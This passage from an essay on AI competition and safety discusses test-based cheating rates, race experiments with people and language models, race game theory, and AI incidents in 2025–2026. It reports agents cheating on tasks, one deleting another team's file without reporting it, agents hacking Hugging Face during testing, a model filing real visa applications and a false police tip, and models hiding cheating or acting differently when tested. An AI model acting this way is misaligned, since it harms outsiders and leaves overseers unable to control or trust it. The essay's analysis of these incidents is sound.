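Self-interest doesn't explain all the signatures, though. Employees of Meta and of Thinking Machines, a much younger company, also signed, and neither company was leading the race. And a speed limit is easier to agree on if a company expects to gain from it. Carmakers that already met California's emission standards had a similar reason to want them adopted elsewhere. Suspicion about companies' motives bears more on who should design and enforce the limit than on whether to have one.

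### How much safety varies under the same competition

Companies selling in the same market produce models that differ in safety, which suggests that competition doesn't largely determine how careful companies are. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

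The table combines the rates on Gray Swan's front page with others from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
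| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's three models alone cover most of the range. Google faced much the same rivals when it released each of them, so something else must explain the difference, such as how it trained each model or how large the model is. The estimates are rough (the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the small differences near the top mean little, but the large ones are probably real.

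These figures can't show whether competition makes every company less careful. If it doubled every company's cheating rate, the table would look just as varied. The table does suggest that a company can be much safer without leaving the race, since OpenAI's models are among the most capable in the world and cheat the least.

Customers also notice cheating at least some of the time, and companies that buy an agent don't want it to delete their files. Competition may therefore push cheating rates down. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5 did. Filters against chemical weapons are a harder test, because the harm would fall mainly on people who aren't customers. A single attempt to get around them worked 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. The three models rank in the same order on cheating, which hints that some developers are more careful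 in general, but three models is a very small sample.

Other tests give different rankings. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of tests, compared with 7.8% and 9.1% for the two Anthropic models (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Google's newest models cheat more than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's test, but they are among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company can be ahead on one kind of safety and behind on another, so a single test is a poor guide to how competition affects safety overall.

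### An AI race played for two pounds

Researchers cannot assign companies to different levels of competition or danger, so some have run experiments with people instead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a simplified race based on the many-round model described earlier, which Han helped develop.

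Two players each ran a company. In every round, each chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Once five rounds had been played, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, or the two split it if they were tied.

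The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was

chance of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no setback.

The payoffs explain what a sensible player might do. This table gives the expected earnings over nine rounds for players who never change course.

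| Own play | Rival's play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At 10%, a player does better by playing unsafe whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival's choice.

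Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how they would play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time.

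The game's rules may partly explain the first result. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race, that one round carries a 10% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 90%, and yields about 99 units on average. When the maximum is 60%, it yields about 103. The difference between the groups would therefore hardly matter to a player who planned only one unsafe round.

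### Did players copy each other?

The researchers also ran analyses they hadn't planned in advance. In the main one, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was in an average race position, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. In the type of analysis they had originally registered, the effect was smaller, about 1.3 times, and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

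The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe play. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the two differed only in whether they included each player's first move. The effect also didn't hold among players who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent. In that group, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely than those who were behind to play unsafely again.

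Players tended to copy their opponents, as the assumption that rivals answer laxity with laxity predicts, but this included becoming safer after an opponent's safe move. Because players had only two choices, the analysis can't separate a response to unsafe moves from a response to safe ones. The copying is therefore evidence of strategic interaction, but not specifically of a race to the bottom.

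A bigger limitation of the experiment as a test of competition is that every player had a rival, so there was no comparison group of people developing the technology alone. The results can show that people who were already competing paid attention to each other, but not that competition made anyone less careful.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game instead of people. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. Humans averaged 56%, but individuals differed from one another much more than separate runs of the same model did.

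The models' choices also depended on different things. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so it came closer than people did to the behavior Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted.

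The researchers also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These results give little support to the prediction that more competitors mean more danger, but adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of players.

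It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Instructions also affected the results. Unsafe play was 51 to 98 percentage points higher when models were told to act as the most risk-tolerant executive than when they were told to act as the most cautious one. If AI agents ever help to run AI companies, their employers' instructions may matter more than how competitive the market is.

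### From two pounds to trillions

The prize in the human experiment was £2, while Karpf notes that Anthropic had put its potential market at $30 trillion. People playing for so little may take risks for fun that they would never take with a company. But a larger prize would also make winning more tempting, so it is unclear whether the small stakes led players to take more risk or less. The players were also individuals making a choice every few minutes, with no board, no regulator and no reputation to protect.

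Two other differences matter more. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, as in the main version of Han's earlier model. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would take more risks if the harm fell on strangers, which is the main worry about AI. Players could also see exactly what their rival had done in each round. AI companies can read each other's frameworks and test each other's products, but they can't see how many days a rival spent on testing or what it runs internally.

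The experiment is most useful as a check on how people in a race think. Participants responded more clearly to their rival's last move than to whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. If executives are similar, warnings about danger may slow a company less than proof that its rivals have slowed. The pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on the same kind of response to rivals.

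## Where AI differs from the older cases

In the experiment with a £2 prize, reckless players could lose only their own winnings. If a company lost control of a very powerful AI system, the disaster could kill everyone, including its own staff and customers. Polluters rarely face such a risk from their own pollution, because a factory owner can live away from it. AI also differs from the older cases in how much warning its accidents give, how much the first developer wins, how much of a product's safety customers can see, and whether governments are racing as well as companies.

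### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think nobody can stop the race usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building AI regardless of what the other does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an agreement between the United States and China would be extremely unstable because each would have so much to gain from breaking it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner and replies that this argument leaves out the chance that the winner's own AI destroys the winner.

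The essay models two sides that each choose to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it to the other side costs W. Whoever gets there first loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs each side D. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect

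(1 − q)W − qD.

This is positive only if q is below W/(W + D). If W is 10 and D is 90, the threshold is 10%.

| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Build alone | Pause while the other builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 |

At 5%, each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, each side does better by pausing if the other pauses (0 against −10) and by building if the other builds (−18 against −26). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must cooperate to catch a stag. Neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to pause, so the agreement wouldn't need penalties, but each side would still need good evidence that the other was pausing.

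The worse it is to lose the race, the more evidence each side needs that the other will pause. In the 20% case, pausing is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing meant a loss of 90 instead of 10, as bad as the catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 80%. Fear of losing can therefore lead both sides to race as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it can't turn a stag hunt into one.

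The threshold also depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than winning is good. If the two are equal in size, the threshold is 50%, and the writer Hunter Ash argues that deterrence fails unless the risk is well above that. Ash points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have said only that it isn't zero. A 10% risk is enough to make the race a stag hunt if they think a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good.

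This works only if both sides see the risk similarly. If the first side puts the risk at 5% and the second at 20%, the first builds even if the second pauses, and the second then builds too. The problem grows with the number of developers. If each of ten developers independently has a 90% chance of deciding that building is too dangerous, there is still a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

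Each developer may also believe that it is the careful one. Suppose each of two companies puts the risk from its own AI at 5% and the risk from its rival's at 20%. Each then expects a payoff of 5 if it builds alone and −26 if its rival does, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma even though both think the race is dangerous. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it weakened its safety policy, arguing that less careful companies could otherwise take the lead.

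Some leaders may understand the risk and accept it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red. A commenter on the prisoner's dilemma essay says an executive might think fast progress will determine whether they die of old age or live almost forever.

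*Warning Shots*, another essay, is more hopeful. It argues that politicians could ignore most past dangers until a disaster forced them to act, because their own lives weren't at stake, but that they would take AI as seriously as a possible war if they realized it could kill them. Its best comparison is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But the nuclear case also shows that a shared danger doesn't always stop a race. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details and built tens of thousands of warheads.

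AI developers share the danger from their systems only in the worst cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, they harmed a company that had no part in it. Accidents of that size resemble pollution more than nuclear war, because the harm falls on outsiders.

### What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 changed

American aviation became safer partly by learning from frequent, visible accidents that each did limited harm. AI has begun to have similar incidents. In 2025, Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent did most of the work by itself. The Hugging Face breach followed in July 2026, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

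Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes two more cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, researchers told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't notice until late September.

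OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach shows what companies can learn from an accident. It found that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks before the breach. A monitoring tool then flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but staff decided not to stop the test. The report also found that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which gives other developers something specific to look for in their own training. OpenAI delayed its next major model while it reviewed its safety practices.

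The missed signals fit a pattern from industrial accidents that a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* calls "normalization of deviance". People have reasons to ignore a small failure that has no immediate bad result, and they go on ignoring similar failures until something serious happens.

Anthropic and Meta reported their incidents after OpenAI reported its own, and OpenAI's disclosure seems to have encouraged theirs. This may be a small race to the top, but the two companies may just have searched their records more carefully once they knew what to look for.

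The law changed much less. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that OpenAI may not have had to report the breach at all. Of the three state AI laws, only California's was in force at the time, but all three define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the incident also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A company often can't know whether the risk has increased that much until somebody investigates, and one purpose of a report is to start an investigation.

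The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress on July 23, named the Hugging Face breach as an example. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting rule excludes anything that happens during structured testing, which is when the breach occurred. The sponsors' draft dates from three days before the first public news of the breach. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

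Senators were also negotiating a bipartisan safety bill that month. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the talks cited as the main motive the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race could lead to human extinction. If they were right, one employee's warning influenced these senators more than the breach did.

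The White House changed course after Anthropic's October disclosures. In September, its framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, its new task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It asks developers to keep evidence, find the cause, strengthen their controls before restarting, and notify the government, but these practices are voluntary. It also defines a "control incident", in which an agent significantly oversteps its operator's limits without being told to. This definition is progress, because researchers had not agreed on what counts as an AI incident as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems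 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Companies also have a reason to leave things out of these reports. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* explains that American pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish the pilots. AI companies have no similar protection. Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach.

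### Would the worst harms give warning?

A plane crash kills several hundred people at most, and airlines can learn from it. The worst AI accident might leave no one alive to learn from it, so developers would need to learn from smaller accidents, if any came first.

*Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that warning shots are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed. AI systems are very good at some things and poor at others, so a system might try something dangerous before it is capable enough to succeed. The incidents of 2026 support this, since developers or outsiders caught the agents each time and nobody was hurt.

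A more capable system with harmful goals would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior as a result. A clean test record would then be weak evidence of how a model would behave later.

A clean record can mislead people even without deception. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year, there is still a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. Airlines operate so many flights that a dangerous practice soon shows up in the accident figures, but AI developers can't use past accidents to estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster.

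A warning also has to persuade people to act. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions for this, including that the warning come early enough, shock people, clearly involve AI, and turn them against further AI development. If someone used AI to design a pandemic, it would be shocking, but scientists might never trace it to AI. They still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from. Governments would probably also want more AI to help fight the pandemic. Anthropic reacted similarly to the 2025 hacking campaign, arguing that the abilities its model had shown were also crucial for defending against hackers.

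The essay concludes that there may never be a warning that leads to an adequate response. It was written by people who already favor halting frontier development, so its standard for "adequate" is high. The Hugging Face breach was a fairly effective warning by a lower standard. It was sudden, AI plainly caused it, and it led to a pause at OpenAI and many new bills, but it hadn't led to a binding federal rule by mid-September. Brands accepted binding rules within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse, but more than 1,000 people had died in it.

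### How much the first developer wins

Developers in most race models hurry because whoever finishes first gets most of the reward. So far, trailing AI companies have stayed close to the leaders. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

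Matching the leaders' past performance also quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 28 cents in six months. This is the cost of running a model rather than developing one, but its rapid fall means that a company can't charge high prices for long unless it keeps improving its product.

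The leaders still earn a great deal. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. But two companies share that revenue, and others are gaining users. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 1 billion in a year, as PPC Land reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year* (2026), although ChatGPT had a long head start. A company seems to gain from being among the leaders, but not necessarily from being first.

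AI that speeds up AI research could change this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

Faster progress makes the same lead time more valuable. Suppose a follower is always three months behind. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's system is 19% more capable than the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable. The follower still reaches the leader's current capability three months later, unless the leader uses its advantage to stop it. Comparisons of released models may understate the lead, because companies can use their best models internally before releasing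 them.

However, AI can't yet do all of this research alone. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, the better model achieved only 15% of the human method's gain (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). Followers can also use AI to speed up their own research, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to wipe out any lead.

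A small gap between rivals doesn't necessarily make the race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. If followers can easily catch up, enmity is lower, but so is the lead. If both fall by half, safety doesn't change.

Aschenbrenner used similar logic to argue that the United States should race hard to build a large lead, then "cash in" part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. China might attack before the United States had built that lead, and an American government that wanted dominance might not use its lead to make AI safe.

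AI developers may overestimate what they would lose by coming second, as structural biologists did. Biologists could have checked their beliefs against hundreds of past races, but AI developers have no completed race to superintelligence to check theirs against.

### Which kinds of safety customers can see

Customers don't want an agent that cheats, so some safety is part of a good AI product. This gives developers an incentive to be careful, and the owner of a polluting factory has no such incentive. But customers can observe only some kinds of safety, and they have little reason to pay for others.

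| Safety property | Can customers see it? | Who is harmed if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does the task without cheating or damaging files | Often, though sometimes too late | Mostly the customer |
| The agent ignores hidden instructions from attackers | Only by testing it or after an attack | Mostly the customer |
| The model refuses to help make biological weapons | They could test it, but few have a reason to | Mostly other people |
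| The company protects the model's weights from theft | No | Mostly other people |
| Agents stay under control in tests before release | No, unless the company reports a failure | Outsiders such as Hugging Face |

Competition should improve the first property and may improve the second. It does little for the rest, and could make them worse if they cost money or slow a company down. Customers may even dislike some safeguards. For example, a biological weapons filter that also blocks ordinary biology questions makes the product less useful to legitimate researchers.

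The most serious incidents of 2026 were in the last row. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach was for internal use only, and no customer could have avoided the harm by choosing a different product.

Customers can also reward a developer whose agent has become better at hiding its cheating. Suppose two developers each have an agent that cheats on 10 of every 100 tasks, and customers catch 5 of those. One developer reduces the cheating to 4 tasks, of which customers catch 2. The other developer's agent still cheats on 10 but has learned to hide it, so customers catch only 2. The two agents look equally honest to customers. This is another case of the hidden-quality problem, but here the product itself may be concealing its flaws.

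Work on visible safety problems can still help with less visible ones. For example, training an agent to be more honest with customers might also make it easier to control in internal tests. But this benefit isn't reliable, because OpenAI's models were already successful commercial products when its agents escaped.

### Do the United States and China have to race?

Governments have their own reason to want powerful AI first, since it could bring military as well as economic advantages. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The three-month gap for Kimi suggests that China is also close enough to make American officials nervous.

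A race between states could be more dangerous than one between companies. States have no regulator above them to set minimum safety standards, and a government that fears losing has less reason to restrain its own companies. The race could also lead to war, because a country might consider attacking before its rival gained a decisive advantage. However, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either side attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that still looks harmless.

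Agreements would also be hard to check. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would need access to each country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognizable.

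A government can order every company on its territory to slow down, which no company can do to its rivals. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and could verify compliance, they could stop most of the race between companies as well.

It isn't clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China isn't obviously talking or acting publicly as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China. Public behavior is limited evidence, because a government racing in secret would try to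 hide it. But the best Chinese models have been released for anyone to download, which would be an odd way to seek dominance.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if no race existed, because it could discourage cooperation and caution and help start a real one. In a stag hunt with a 20% risk and a very costly defeat, each side pauses only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to pause. If officials hear every week that their rival is racing, their confidence may fall below that level. They then build, which gives the rival a good reason to build too, and a real race begins. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race would make no difference, because each side would build anyway.

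Experts disagree about whether speed would make such mistakes more or less likely. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so faster and more open progress might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a race tends to make both sides more secretive.

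The race for the atomic bomb began with a mistaken belief of this kind. Scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and the United States built an enormous program partly in response. By mid-1942, German officials had given up on making a bomb in time for the war. Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 showing how far behind Germany was, but by then the project no longer depended on the German threat. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when the original reason for it disappeared, but nearly all the other scientists stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

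Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States, far fewer than the Americans had. The United States still deployed about 1,000 new Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force.

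Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, several years before most American officials expected it to. The history shows that fear is a poor guide to what a rival is doing, but it doesn't show that China is harmless. Satellite images eventually allowed governments to count missile silos. They can also reveal a large data center, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.
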